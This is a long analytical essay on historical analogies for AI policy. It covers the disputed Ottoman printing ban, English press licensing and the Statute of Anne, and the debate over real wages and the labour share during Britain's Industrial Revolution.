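As a graduate student reading for an exam, Kathryn Schwartz came across a reference to a 1485 ban on printing by Sultan Bayezid II. She had read many Ottoman decrees but had never seen that one. Her search for it led to Schwartz (2017), *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, and her former teacher, the historian Ann Blair, later reviewed the evidence in a memorial talk, Blair (2023), *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*.

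Various books mention four Ottoman bans on printing. Schwartz found evidence of only two decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered that nobody stop European booksellers from selling books in Arabic in the empire. In 1727 Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to print in Istanbul. Müteferrika included the decree in his first book, and Schwartz concluded that he did so to promote his press.

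Schwartz then traced the story back through the footnotes. The earliest source she found was a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, who wrote that Bayezid and Selim had forbidden their people to use printed books on pain of death. Thevet gave no evidence. He had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic, and he was sued by a man whose account of Brazil he had published. Two centuries later, an official at the French royal library supplied the date 1515, citing manuscript notes that nobody can now identify. Schwartz suspected that these also went back to Thevet.

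Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, a better-placed witness, denied that there was any ban. He spoke the language of the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, and lived among them as a prisoner of war in the late seventeenth century. He wrote that the Turks did not print their books, but that this was not "because they are prohibited to print".

The story survived because Europeans liked an explanation that made the Ottomans look backward, and because nineteenth-century Ottoman reformers used the history of printing to argue that modernity required limits on religion. The historian Bernard Lewis later added to its credibility by endorsing it. In the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduced, Schwartz concludes only that the sources available today "do not support the notion that the sultans banned printing".

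This caution is warranted because few early records survive. When a historian claimed in 1911 that an edict against printing existed, a critic replied that he could not have seen it, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. That is a good reason to distrust the claim, but if no edicts survive from those years, the absence of this one doesn't show that Selim never issued a ban. The case against the ban therefore depends more on Thevet's unreliability, Marsigli's denial and the decree of 1588. That decree protected people who sold printed books, which is hard to reconcile with a death penalty for using them. It fits better with a narrower rule against printing such books locally.

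Some historians suspect a narrower rule. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, relays John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that one early reference concerns limits on non-Muslims printing in the language of their Muslim rulers. Pearse also quotes an early European report that the Ottomans would not print their scriptures because printed scriptures would no longer be scriptures, and would not put up public clocks because clocks would weaken the authority of the muezzins. If the report is accurate, it describes a reluctance to print that need not have involved a law.

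### Why a sultan might refuse a useful machine

In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2010), Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin accept that nobody has authenticated the edict, but they still think the sultans severely restricted printing in Arabic script. Jewish immigrants had a press in Istanbul by 1493 and Armenians had one in the 1560s, so the skills were available, but Muslims printed nothing in their own script for more than two centuries. The decree of 1727 announced that printing would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden", which suggests that something had been holding it back.

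Their explanation is that the sultan needed religious scholars to tell people he had a right to rule, which made taxes easier to collect. The scholars' authority came from teaching students in person, and cheap books would have weakened it. The sultan could then have lost revenue even as his subjects grew richer.

In the model, θ measures how much a technology is used, from 1 (no use) to the level that makes society richest. Output is proportional to θ. The ruler's share of output is proportional to e^(γθ), where γ is negative if the technology weakens his control over his subjects. His revenue is therefore proportional to θ × e^(γθ), and it grows with further use only while 1 + γθ is above zero.

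Suppose society would be richest at θ = 3, and γ is −0.5. On a scale where the constant is 100 coins, the ruler collects 61 coins with no printing, 74 at θ = 2 and 67 at θ = 3. He will therefore allow printing only up to θ = 2, although allowing it up to 3 would raise his subjects' output by half. If γ is below −1, any printing costs him money, so he bans it.

Coşgel and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why the Ottomans adopted guns within decades of encountering them in the 1380s. Guns brought conquests and made it easier to force people to pay. In Europe, kings and cities had begun to rely less on the Church's blessing long before Gutenberg, and a printer who faced a ban could move to a neighbouring state. By the 1720s the Ottoman religious establishment had lost much of its standing through corruption and family privilege, so the sultan had less to lose from printed books.

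This is a better explanation than the claim that the Ottomans disliked new things, which cannot explain why they adopted guns. But nobody can measure γ for sixteenth-century Istanbul, and the model shows only that a restriction could have served the sultan's interests, not that he imposed one. A permit doesn't prove an earlier ban either. Venice gave a German printer an exclusive right to print in 1469 without having banned printing first, and Müteferrika's permit was also exclusive. Aleppo, inside the empire, is also an exception, since a press there began printing Christian books in Arabic type in 1706, two decades before the permit.

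The evidence from after 1727 is ambiguous too. Ottoman Turkish presses produced only 33 titles in the rest of the century, fewer than one might expect if a ban had been the main obstacle until then. Low demand for printed books could explain this, since historians estimate that literacy was only 2 or 3 percent around 1800. But the permit still excluded religious works, probably the most popular kind, and the government did not lift that restriction until 1802.

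Of the groups said to have opposed the Ottoman press, calligraphers have the least evidence against them. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, finds that calligraphers and religious scholars were indispensable to Istanbul's Imperial Press. The calligraphers helped make printed pages attractive to readers used to manuscripts, and the scholars edited and checked texts. Most of her evidence is from the nineteenth century, so it cannot rule out earlier opposition. Coşgel and colleagues do credit a scribes' guild with delaying the press, but that guild was in Paris and the delay lasted only about twenty years.

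### If there was no ban

Printing in Ottoman Turkish still came nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, and the lesson for AI depends on why.

Most Ottoman readers may have been content with manuscripts. *The Order and Disorder of Communication*, a history of Ottoman writing and reading, describes the Ottomans as familiar with print but choosing to circulate their writings in handwritten copies. Schwartz objected to asking why they printed so "late", since the question treats Europe's timetable as normal. One can accept that objection and still wonder what the Ottomans missed. But if people simply didn't want the printing press, the episode is not evidence about regulation.

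If Coşgel and colleagues are instead right about the sultans' motives, LeCun can keep a version of his lesson, which is that governments may suppress a technology that would make their people better off. But this warning applies to rulers who protect their own power, and has little bearing on rules that protect the public from accidents or weapons. The model also has an alarming implication that neither LeCun nor Al Olama mentions. A ruler in the model welcomes any technology that strengthens his power, as the sultans welcomed guns. If governments today behave the same way, they may regulate AI too little where it helps them watch or coerce their citizens.

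### England's licensers

England's controls on printing grew out of rules older than the press. *Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies* (Harvey, 2005) begins with the Constitutions of Oxford of 1407, church rules that the authorities revived in the 1520s. The Crown at first used printing for its own laws and proclamations. Then it required printers to obtain approval before publishing, and the Star Chamber, a royal court, limited how many printers could operate. Offenders faced prison, heavy fines and mutilation.

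The Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, helped the Crown control the press. Protection from competitors gave the guild a commercial reason to hunt for illegal presses. In 1603 James I gave the company exclusive rights to print primers, among other works, according to Primary Sources on Copyright, a collection of historical documents. The system had gaps and loopholes, which Robertson describes in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*.

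Parliament renewed the arrangement in the Licensing Act of 1662. The philosopher John Locke was among those who wanted to end it. In January 1693 he wrote to his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament, that the stationers' monopolies were harming learning. The monopolies made it nearly impossible to publish improved editions, according to RealKM's *Open access to scholarly knowledge* (2021). Licensing lapsed in 1695, and Willinsky's *When the Law Advances Access to Learning* (2017) describes a great wave of piracy and sedition that followed.

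Primary Sources on Copyright records that in December 1709 a group of leading stationers complained to the House of Commons that rivals were reprinting their books without consent, "even to their utter Ruin". Parliament responded in 1710 with the Statute of Anne, the beginning of modern copyright. It protected new books for fourteen years, and an author still alive at the end of that term could renew the protection once.

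*Understanding technology regulation through history* (Cinar, 2025) studies who shaped the rules on printing between the 1470s and 1710. It finds that the authorities supported printing until it threatened their interests, and that much of the later regulation resulted from bargains between interest groups. Once the state and the Stationers' Company had allied, only outside disruption could correct the alliance's abuses. Economic power mattered most throughout, and people without money or a direct stake in printing had little influence.

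In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), Cinar compares the stationers to today's technology giants, which influence how governments regulate AI. He concludes that a wide range of groups should take part in regulating a new technology, to prevent monopoly and censorship. His findings about who had power are more convincing than this recommendation. England never tried giving readers, authors and small printers a real say from the start, so its history cannot show that doing so would have worked. If outsiders rarely influence the rules, anyone who recommends including them also has to explain how they would gain that influence. Even the reform of 1710 began with a petition from rich booksellers. Cinar offers the history as a way to notice patterns rather than a source of prescriptions, and he relies mainly on other historians' work.

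### Two lessons from the same censors

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, sees the history of press censorship as a reason to pass fewer laws about AI. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that the future "needs protection from the law". He sees a recurring cycle in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then legislate. The Church first hailed printing as a "divine art" and later drew up an index of forbidden books. In the 1950s American senators held hearings on whether comic books caused juvenile delinquency, and publishers censored themselves to avoid regulation. Dickinson thinks laws written for a specific technology tend to favour established companies and go out of date. He would rely mostly on general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and liability for harm, which courts can apply to new cases.

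Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, draws on the same history of censorship to call for new regulators. In *Gutenberg’s message to the AI era* (Brookings, 2024), he argues that governments should regulate AI's effects because they cannot control the technology itself. Anyone can copy and adapt open-source models, just as printers copied Gutenberg's design. Wheeler cites Pope Leo X, who could not control the presses and so tried to control what they printed. He calls the pope's rule "ham-handed" but thinks it shows that oversight of a widely copied technology has to focus on its effects.

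Wheeler and Dickinson disagree less than they seem to. Wheeler, like Dickinson, thinks existing law can deal with AI-assisted scams and discrimination, and Dickinson allows that new technology occasionally needs new law. They differ over unforeseen harms. Wheeler wants expert agencies in place before these occur, while Dickinson doubts that legislators or agencies can know enough to act early.

The history does not fully support either man's argument. Leo's rule required approval before publication, which is different from dealing with a book's effects, and Luther's pamphlets were all over Germany within five years. The rule is better evidence that such control fails than that it can work. Wheeler's claim that nobody can control a copied technology depends on the case. Coşgel and colleagues point out that a typeface is easier to police than individual titles, and that competition between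 states made suppression harder in Europe. Whether AI is as easy to police as a typeface depends on chips, data centres and treaties.

Most of Dickinson's examples are fears that now look foolish or censorship that now looks tyrannical. Such a list will make new laws look bad, and it leaves out the Statute of Anne, a book-trade law whose basic idea has lasted three centuries. Between 1695 and 1710, England came fairly close to what he recommends, with no licensing and only general law to restrain printers. Much of what the authorities called sedition in those years would now count as ordinary political argument, which supports him. But general law did not stop enough piracy to satisfy the booksellers.

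His own account of the Crown also gives a reason to act early. English officials turned to licensing because punishment came too late, after a pamphlet's copies had already spread. Their purpose was bad, but they were right about the timing. People who want AI companies to test models before release make the same argument about harms that no court could undo.

### What an archive could settle

A copy of Selim's order could still turn up, perhaps in an ambassador's letters. It would overturn Schwartz's conclusion and confirm half of Al Olama's story. A petition from the calligraphers would support Al Olama's account of the motive and weaken the economists'. In England, historians can compare licensing records with surviving books to estimate how often printers ignored the rules.

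A decree could not show what Ottoman Muslims would have done with a press in 1515, but a comparison with Ottoman Jews and Armenians might, because those communities had presses under the same sultans. Historians could check whether literacy or trade grew faster among them than among Muslims, though the communities differed in so many other ways that the result would be rough.

New documents would do even less to settle the argument between Dickinson and Wheeler, who already agree that the censors were clumsy and wanted to protect their own power. They disagree about whether a modern agency would behave the same way, and whether courts can be left to deal with the worst harms from AI after they happen. The records of agencies that approve medicines and aircraft are better evidence on the first question than anything from the Star Chamber, and the second depends on what AI systems can do.

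## Did the Industrial Revolution make workers better or worse off?

People who find the Industrial Revolution reassuring stress the lasting abundance it brought, while those who find it alarming stress how little the first two generations of industrial workers gained. Both can be right, and Econlib, an online economics library, describes the historians' dispute as one about when living standards rose. Most optimists think the rise was under way by the 1810s or 1820s, or even earlier, while pessimists see no marked improvement until the 1840s or 1850s, most of a working life later.

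Much of the evidence consists of estimates of real wages. The estimates differ a good deal, mainly because researchers filled gaps in the records in different ways.

### Building a real wage series

Historians estimate real wages by taking pay from employers' account books and adjusting it for prices, so the result depends on what they assume workers bought. Suppose a labourer's pay rises by 10 percent over twenty years, while food becomes 20 percent more expensive and clothing 40 percent cheaper. If he spends three-quarters of his money on food and the rest on clothing, his cost of living rises by 5 percent and his real wage also rises by about 5 percent. If he spends only 60 percent on food, his cost of living falls by 4 percent and his real wage rises by 15 percent, three times as much. Prices in early industrial Britain did diverge like this, because machines made cotton cheaper while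 war and tariffs made food more expensive.

Workers' yearly income also depended on how many days they worked. At 10 pence a day, a man earns 2,500 pence in a year of 250 working days and 3,000 pence in a year of 300. He earns 20 percent more in the longer year but has fifty fewer days of rest. Most records give only the daily rate, so historians have had to guess the number of days. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided the guess by collecting payments to workers hired by the year. They conclude that estimates from day wages make medieval workers look too rich and workers in the Industrial Revolution too poor.

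Unemployment can raise the average wage without raising anyone's pay. If a village has ten spinners earning 3 pence a day and ten weavers earning 9 pence, the average wage is 6 pence. If a machine then puts all the spinners out of work, the average wage of those still employed is 9 pence, which is 50 percent higher.

The answer also depends on whose wages the historian counts. Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology* (2026) compares handloom weavers with factory workers in the cotton trade. The weavers earned roughly twice as much in 1806, but 25 percent less by 1820. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) follows the weavers for longer. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. There were 37,000 weavers in 1780, 240,000 in 1820 and only 43,000 in 1850, so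 many people entered the trade just before it collapsed.

Acemoglu and Johnson write that the weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. They call the collapse "incontrovertible", though they acknowledge that economists still dispute what happened to wages in the economy as a whole. Weekly pay understates how badly the weavers fared because, according to the IMF, many of them were working eighteen-hour days to earn it.

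### The main estimates

Most later work starts from Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998). Feinstein estimated the earnings of male and female manual workers across many occupations and built a new index of what they paid for food, rent and other goods. On his figures, real wages rose by 12 percent between 1780 and 1840, or about 0.2 percent a year. After allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, he concluded that the standard of living of an average working-class family improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

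Gregory Clark is the best-known recent optimist. His *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005) used building workers' wages and found that real wages had no trend before 1800. In work published in 2010, he put the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 at 46.5 percent. He also thinks output per person grew by only 29 percent between 1760 and 1860, whereas Crafts had estimated 73 percent. If Clark is right about both wages and output, workers gained more from the Industrial Revolution than anyone else did.

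Robert Allen disputes both claims. In *Pessimism preserved* (2007), he compared the price indices behind Feinstein's and Clark's wages and combined the best parts of each into a new index, which was much closer to Feinstein's. In *Engels' pause* (2009), he challenged Clark's figures for output. Clark had estimated rents from the new leases that charities granted on their property. During the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars, new leases cost more than old ones, so Clark overestimated both rents and national income in 1801. If income in 1801 was lower than Clark thought, it must have grown faster afterwards. Estimates of national income by three people at the time range from £204 million to £243 million, which fits the older figure of £232 million that Allen prefers.

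Allen also tried using Clark's wages in place of his own. He still found a pause, though a weaker one.

| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen's revision of Feinstein | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark (2010) | 46.5% |

Allen is not neutral about a rival's work, but Crafts, who rejects much of Allen's account of who gained, also sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wages, or those of Humphries and Weisdorf. Their agreement makes the lower estimates more credible as a guide to what a normal week's work would buy. How many days people worked is harder to settle. Humphries and Weisdorf attribute early growth to an "Industrious Revolution", in which people worked more. If they are right, families did have more money than Feinstein thought, but they gave up free time to earn some of it.

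### Did employers keep the difference?

According to Allen's article, British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent. These are the two numbers that people in the AI debate cite most often. Over the next sixty years, according to the same article, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the first period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the slums of Manchester in the 1840s. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey used the 1780–1840 figures in *The Technology Trap* (2019) as a warning about AI.

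The figures seem to imply a large fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. If wages and output are in the same prices, the labour share is the real wage divided by output per worker. Over the sixty years, the real wage rose by 12 percent and output per worker by 46 percent, so the labour share should have fallen by 23 percent (1.12 / 1.46 ≈ 0.77). If it started at 60 percent of national income, it would have ended at 46 percent.

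Allen's estimate of the labour share falls by less than that, from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth. Allen published growth of 12 percent for real wages and 46 percent for output per worker, but Crafts found a slip in each figure, and these help explain the difference. The 12 percent is Feinstein's figure, whereas Allen's calculations used his own price index, which gives 18 percent. The method Allen describes for output per worker gives 39 percent, not 46. With the corrected figures, the labour share falls by 15 percent, which would take it from 60 to 51 percent.

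Crafts's more basic objection is that Allen measured wages and output in different prices. Suppose a worker makes ten yards of cloth a week, which sell for 10 pence a yard, and he is paid 60 of the 100 pence. A machine then doubles his output to twenty yards, but the price falls to 5 pence a yard. The cloth still sells for 100 pence and he still gets 60, so his share has not changed. If he spends his wages on bread, and the price of bread has not changed, he is no better off. His employer has gained nothing either. The gains have gone to people who buy cloth, some of whom live abroad.

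Economists therefore distinguish between two kinds of real wage. The consumption wage is pay adjusted for the prices of what workers buy, which measures their standard of living. The product wage is pay adjusted for the prices of everything the country produces, and only the product wage can be compared with output to find the labour share. Allen had to use the consumption wage because nobody had yet published a good annual price index for national output. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published one in 2015, and Crafts used it. By his figures, output per worker rose by 38 percent between 1780 and 1840, the consumption wage by 21 percent and the product wage by 44 percent. The labour share rose slightly, from 57 to 59 percent.

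In the final version of the paper, Crafts (2022) again concludes that the labour share changed little. British exports became so much cheaper that a given quantity bought 44 percent less from abroad in 1840 than in 1801, so foreigners received part of the gain from British workers' higher productivity.

Allen had anticipated the objection about prices. He also calculated the labour share in current money, which requires no price index, and it still fell, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. Allen and Crafts therefore also disagree because they use different estimates of national income in current money for a handful of years.

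The best evidence for deciding between Allen and Crafts comes from a later study by Allen himself. Several writers of the time drew up social tables, which list how many families belonged to each class and what they earned. Allen (2019) used these tables to estimate that labour received 56.6 percent of national income in both 1798 and 1846. This strongly supports Crafts, although Crafts's own series is imprecise. It jumps from 59 percent in 1840 to 65 in 1850, then drops back to 60 in 1860, which is unlikely to have happened in a real economy. Figures this imprecise could obscure a fall of a few percentage points, but probably not a fall of 23 percent.

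Industrialists did get richer. In Crafts's tables, capital's share of income rose from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, while landowners' share fell from 22 to 8.5 percent. He calls this a redistribution from the old rich to the new rich, and therefore thinks the Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent for AI shifting income from workers to the owners of machines.

However, Crafts's tables also show a pause in the growth of living standards. Between 1790 and 1830, output per worker rose by about 20 percent, while the consumption wage, which measures what workers' pay could buy, rose by less than 5 percent. Employers did not take the rest of the gain, but workers could still buy little more than they could forty years earlier.

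Crafts replies that one should compare this with what would have happened without the Industrial Revolution. Britain's population grew by 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, while studies of the earlier economy suggest that it could have supported slightly under 0.5 percent a year without wages falling. By 1820, Britain had about 35 percent more people than that slower rate would have produced. In earlier times, each extra 1 percent of people cut real wages by about 0.7 percent. At that rate, wages should have dropped by about a quarter, but they rose by 12 percent. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, likewise suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome under the circumstances.

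This is a serious argument, and it is easy to miss if one looks only at a flat line on a chart. But it assumes that the population would have grown just as fast without the new industries. If some couples married earlier or had more children because the mills offered work, then industry caused part of the population pressure it is credited with withstanding.

### One wage series and three time windows

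People can disagree about wages even if they use the same series. Allen published average real wage growth rates of 0.39 percent a year from 1760 to 1800, zero from 1800 to 1830, 0.86 percent from 1830 to 1860, and 1.61 percent from 1860 to 1900. He also published rates for output per worker over the same periods. If we assume steady growth within each period, we can estimate the change in either measure between any two dates.

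The wage rose 8.1 percent from 1780 to 1800, did not change from 1800 to 1830, and rose 8.9 percent from 1830 to 1840. Compounded, these changes give a rise of 18 percent from 1780 to 1840. The other figures are calculated the same way.

| Time window | Real wage | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | +18% | +42% |
| 1820 to 1870 | +52% | +65% |
| 1780 to 1900 | +165% | +168% |

Someone who looks only at the first row will conclude that workers got less than half of the growth in output. Someone who looks only at the second will conclude that they got most of it, and that wage growth of 50% in fifty years was a success. In the third row, wages and output grew almost equally, and the pause is no longer visible in the total. All three rows are correct, within the limits of Allen's data.

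None of these three periods is the natural one to use. The first ends just as wages were starting to rise quickly. The second leaves out most of the bad years and includes the good decade after 1860. The third covers 120 years, longer than anyone lived. A child who started work at ten in 1780 would have been seventy in 1840, so the first period is closest to one person's experience. A government deciding whether to encourage factories would also have had reason to look at the third.

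### Heights, deaths and family work

Historians have also used height as a measure of hardship, because it does not depend on prices and children who are hungry or often ill grow into shorter adults. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory studied the records of military recruits in *Height, Health and History* (1990) and found that average height, after earlier gains, fell among men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. That would suggest that conditions for children were getting worse just as wages were beginning to recover.

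But the recruits were volunteers, and when civilian wages rise, healthy young men have less reason to join the army. Recruits may then get shorter even if the population does not. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz made this objection in 2017, and it makes the evidence from heights hard to rely on.

Mortality is better evidence than wages. Life expectancy at birth in England rose from the thirties in the 1780s to about forty in the 1820s, then hardly changed for almost half a century. The industrial cities did much worse than the national average. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s. Wages were usually higher in those cities than in the countryside, so a family that moved to one for better pay could gain on any wage index and still see more of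 its children die.

Most wage series also focus on men, although families lived on what all their members earned. The historian Benjamin Schneider, whose research O'Connor describes, found that hand spinning had employed nearly one in six women and children, or 8 percent of the whole population, and that machines eliminated it in slightly more than fifty years. The machines created other jobs, but these often went to other people. Many of the women found only seasonal and insecure farm work, and some found no work at all.

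Suppose a man earned 100 pence a week in 1780, and his wife and daughters earned another 40 by spinning. By 1840, a man in the same job earned 12 percent more in real terms, but the women could find only 5 pence worth of work. The family's income fell 16 percent, from 140 pence to 117, even though the man's wage rose modestly. These numbers are invented, but a fall in income is plausible for families in villages that had relied on spinning.

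Past & Present's *A historical episode of job destroying technology* explains that Britain had no labour force survey, so nobody can say exactly how many women lost work to machines and stayed unemployed. Schneider instead compared what the traveller Arthur Young wrote about women's work in 1770 and 1771 with what the same parishes told the Poor Law Commissioners, who were investigating poor relief in the 1830s. The comparison is reasonable evidence that jobs disappeared, but weak evidence of how much income each family lost.

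Children's work complicates the measurement of living standards. A child's wage raised the family's income, so leaving it out would make some families look poorer than they were. But treating it purely as a gain seems wrong when the child may have been eight years old and working twelve hours a day. Jane Humphries read more than 600 autobiographies by working-class men for *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010) and found that boys started work younger during the main decades of industrialisation than before or afterwards. Parliament did not ban children under nine from most textile mills until 1833.

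### The argument in 2025 and 2026

This evidence has become part of a political dispute about AI. In his August 2025 Washington Post article, Pethokoukis accepted the story of stagnant wages and feared that policymakers would not wait so long for the gains this time and would slow AI down. ITIF replied in December that he had misread the history, and called the pessimistic story contested at best and simply wrong at worst.

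"Contested" is a fair description. The case for "wrong" depends mainly on two articles that ITIF does not name. One, which appears to be a 1983 paper by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, reports that workers' material gains after 1820 were even bigger than optimists had claimed. Feinstein published much lower estimates fifteen years later. The other, from the journal that published Crafts's article in 2022, reports that the labour share changed little between 1820 and 1870, which is good evidence against the claim that capitalists took most of the gains. Neither finding shows that wages rose before 1820, and both omit the first thirty of the fifty years in Engels' pause.

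ITIF also argues that the name should make people suspicious, because followers of Marx and Engels caused so much suffering. But Allen chose the name, and it has no bearing on the accuracy of the wage figures, which are Feinstein's. ITIF has good grounds for saying that, over the long run, median wages have risen at least fifteenfold, which Marx did not expect, but Pethokoukis would agree with that.

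The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) makes a more careful version of the reassuring case. It accepts that wages grew slowly between 1790 and 1840 but doubts that the period is a useful guide to AI. It argues that the mix of jobs in Britain changed little until the 1850s, that unemployment was generally modest, and that employment grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. It adds that wages grew no more slowly between 1790 and 1840 than in the previous half-century. Like Crafts, it prefers to adjust wages for the price of what the country produced. It concludes that employers paid fairly, that food was the problem, and that politicians rather than machines were to blame.

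Some of this is persuasive. If Britain did not have mass unemployment during the Industrial Revolution, people who predict it from AI need other evidence, and The Economist is right that they are forecasting something new. But Britain's population roughly tripled over that century, so job growth shows that a larger population found work, not that spinners or weavers did. The comparison with earlier wages depends on which series is used. In Crafts's table, the consumption wage grew by about 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1790 and 0.3 percent a year between 1790 and 1840.

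The Economist's preferred measure is the right one for finding out whether employers kept an unusually large share, but that was not what worried workers. A family that spent most of its income on food would have cared about the price of bread, whoever was to blame for it.

The historians Schneider and Vipond (2023) make the opposite complaint to ITIF's. In *The Past and Future of Work*, they argue that simplistic histories of the Industrial Revolution make people who discuss automation too optimistic. They consider recent decades a poor guide because computers mostly helped workers rather than replacing them. They suggest that machines "may" have displaced more labour from about 1750 to 1850 than at any time since, and that this may be the only period when displacement reached the scale some technologists now predict. The Economist's figures on the mix of jobs suggest that displacement was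 not greater then, though Schneider's later work on spinners suggests that such totals can miss a great deal.

Sarah O'Connor, writing in the Financial Times in 2026, thinks both sides are relying on the wrong evidence. She describes the debate among technologists as one person saying that real wages rose, another bringing up Engels' pause, and the first responding with a different measure of real wages. She has doubts about the data and about how well the period fits the present, and she also objects that averages hide who won and who lost. She recommends other sources, including novels of the time such as Elizabeth Gaskell's *North and South*, which the economist Martha Gimbel has suggested reading to learn how people experienced the change.

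O'Connor is right that no wage series could have shown what happened to the hand-spinners. But readers of a novel cannot tell whether the family in it was typical, which is a problem statistics were meant to solve. O'Connor ends with Sissy in Charles Dickens's *Hard Times*, whose teacher asks her whether a nation with fifty million pounds is prosperous. Sissy says she can't know unless she knows who has the money and whether any of it is hers. Allen and Crafts were trying to find out who had the money when they estimated the labour share. Finding out whether workers in a particular trade had any of it takes records like the parish replies that Schneider used, and for most trades nobody has yet done that work.

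## Why did wages lag and then rise, and would the same happen with AI?

If Allen and Feinstein are right, British workers' output grew for about forty years while their real wages barely rose. To apply this to AI, we need to know what held wages down and what later let them rise. If wages lagged because the country hadn't yet built enough machines, workers today may mainly need patience. If wages rose only because new kinds of work appeared and workers gained bargaining power, patience could be a mistake. And if the main causes of the lag were a long war and expensive bread, it may have had little to do with technology.

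### Wages that waited for capital

Allen thinks the lag was part of how the Industrial Revolution worked. In his account, new technology could make workers more productive only once they had the equipment, buildings and towns needed to use it. Employers could rarely replace machines with workers, or workers with machines. He puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at about 0.2 in 1810, so if labour became 10 percent more expensive relative to capital, employers would use only about 2 percent more capital for each worker.

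Suppose a town has 100 weavers and 100 looms, and each loom takes up all of one weaver's time. Someone then improves the design so that one weaver can mind two looms. The owners now need only 50 weavers to run the 100 looms, so they have no reason to raise pay, and their profits go up. They spend some of the profit on more looms. When there are 150, the town makes 50% more cloth than it used to, but it needs only 75 weavers, so pay still hasn't risen. The owners run short of weavers and start to bid for them only when there are nearly 200 looms.

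Allen's model is less rigid than this, but wages in it lag for the same reason. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers, on average, saved nothing, so the money for new capital must have come from landlords and businessmen. Allen estimates that landlords saved about 14 percent of their rents and businessmen about 20 percent of their profits.

Suppose workers receive £60 of every £100 of national income, landlords £20 and businessmen £20. Savings then come to about £6.70. If workers' income falls to £50 and landlords' to £10, while businessmen's doubles to £40, savings rise to about £9.20. The two sets of shares are close to Allen's estimates for the late eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries. Actual investment rose more than in this example, from about 6 percent of national income in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s, probably partly because of enthusiasm for canals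 and railways.

Over the same period, the annual return on capital rose from about 10 percent to more than 20. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. Allen points out that this happened around the time of the *Communist Manifesto* (1848). Marx had expected income to shift from workers to capitalists, and in Allen's model it did, but the capitalists invested part of it, which ended the stagnation in wages.

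Allen set the model to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it then reproduced the timing of the changes in between, which counts in its favour. But he also adjusted the rate of technical progress until the model matched national output, and he had output estimates for only a few years, so other models might fit just as well.

A more serious difficulty is that the shift of income away from workers may never have happened. Crafts found that the labour share changed little, and Allen's later work with social tables supports this. Businessmen gained at the expense of landlords instead. If one applies Allen's saving rates to Crafts's figures for profits and rents, savings rise only from 6.4 percent of national income in 1770 to 7.2 percent in 1860, far too little to fund the investment that took place. But Allen derived those rates from his own, larger estimates of profits. If profits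 were smaller, businessmen must have saved a larger fraction of them. If Crafts is right, Britain paid for its machines and towns without cutting the workers' share, so later growth did not require low wages.

If AI follows Allen's pattern, profits will rise first and pay for data centres, power stations and other capital. Wages will lag until that capital is in place, then catch up. This pattern favours waiting, encouraging investment and not taxing away the profits that finance it. A modern country can also finance investment from pension funds and foreign lenders, however, so it could probably support workers during the lag without depriving industry of capital.

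The prediction that wages will eventually rise also depends on new machines needing workers. In the town with the looms, pay rose because every pair of looms needed a weaver. An AI system that does a whole job by itself doesn't create that demand for workers, however many copies a company runs. In Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, the economist Anton Korinek warns that AI able to perform any cognitive task could leave people few economic roles of their own, and that wages could fall significantly unless governments step in.

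### Machines that took over tasks

Acemoglu and Johnson treat a job as a set of tasks. When a machine takes over tasks from people, employers need fewer people for them, which economists call displacement. When a technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines, demand for labour recovers, which economists call reinstatement. The IMF gives telephone operators, machine technicians and software designers as examples of this new work. Automation can also help workers in a related trade by making something they use cheaper.

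Acemoglu and Johnson dispute a common assumption among economists that if workers produce more, employers will want more of them. They argue that wages depend on what one additional worker would add, which can fall even as average output rises. Suppose ten people weave 100 yards of cloth a day by hand. Their employer buys machines that weave 150 yards a day and need only two people to run them. Output per worker rises from 10 yards to 75, but a third worker would add nothing, so the employer has no reason to hire one at any wage.

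Workers also need some power to claim a share of the gains. In early industrial Britain the law stopped them from bargaining together, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. Factory owners reportedly agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another local employer, and the government did nothing to stop them.

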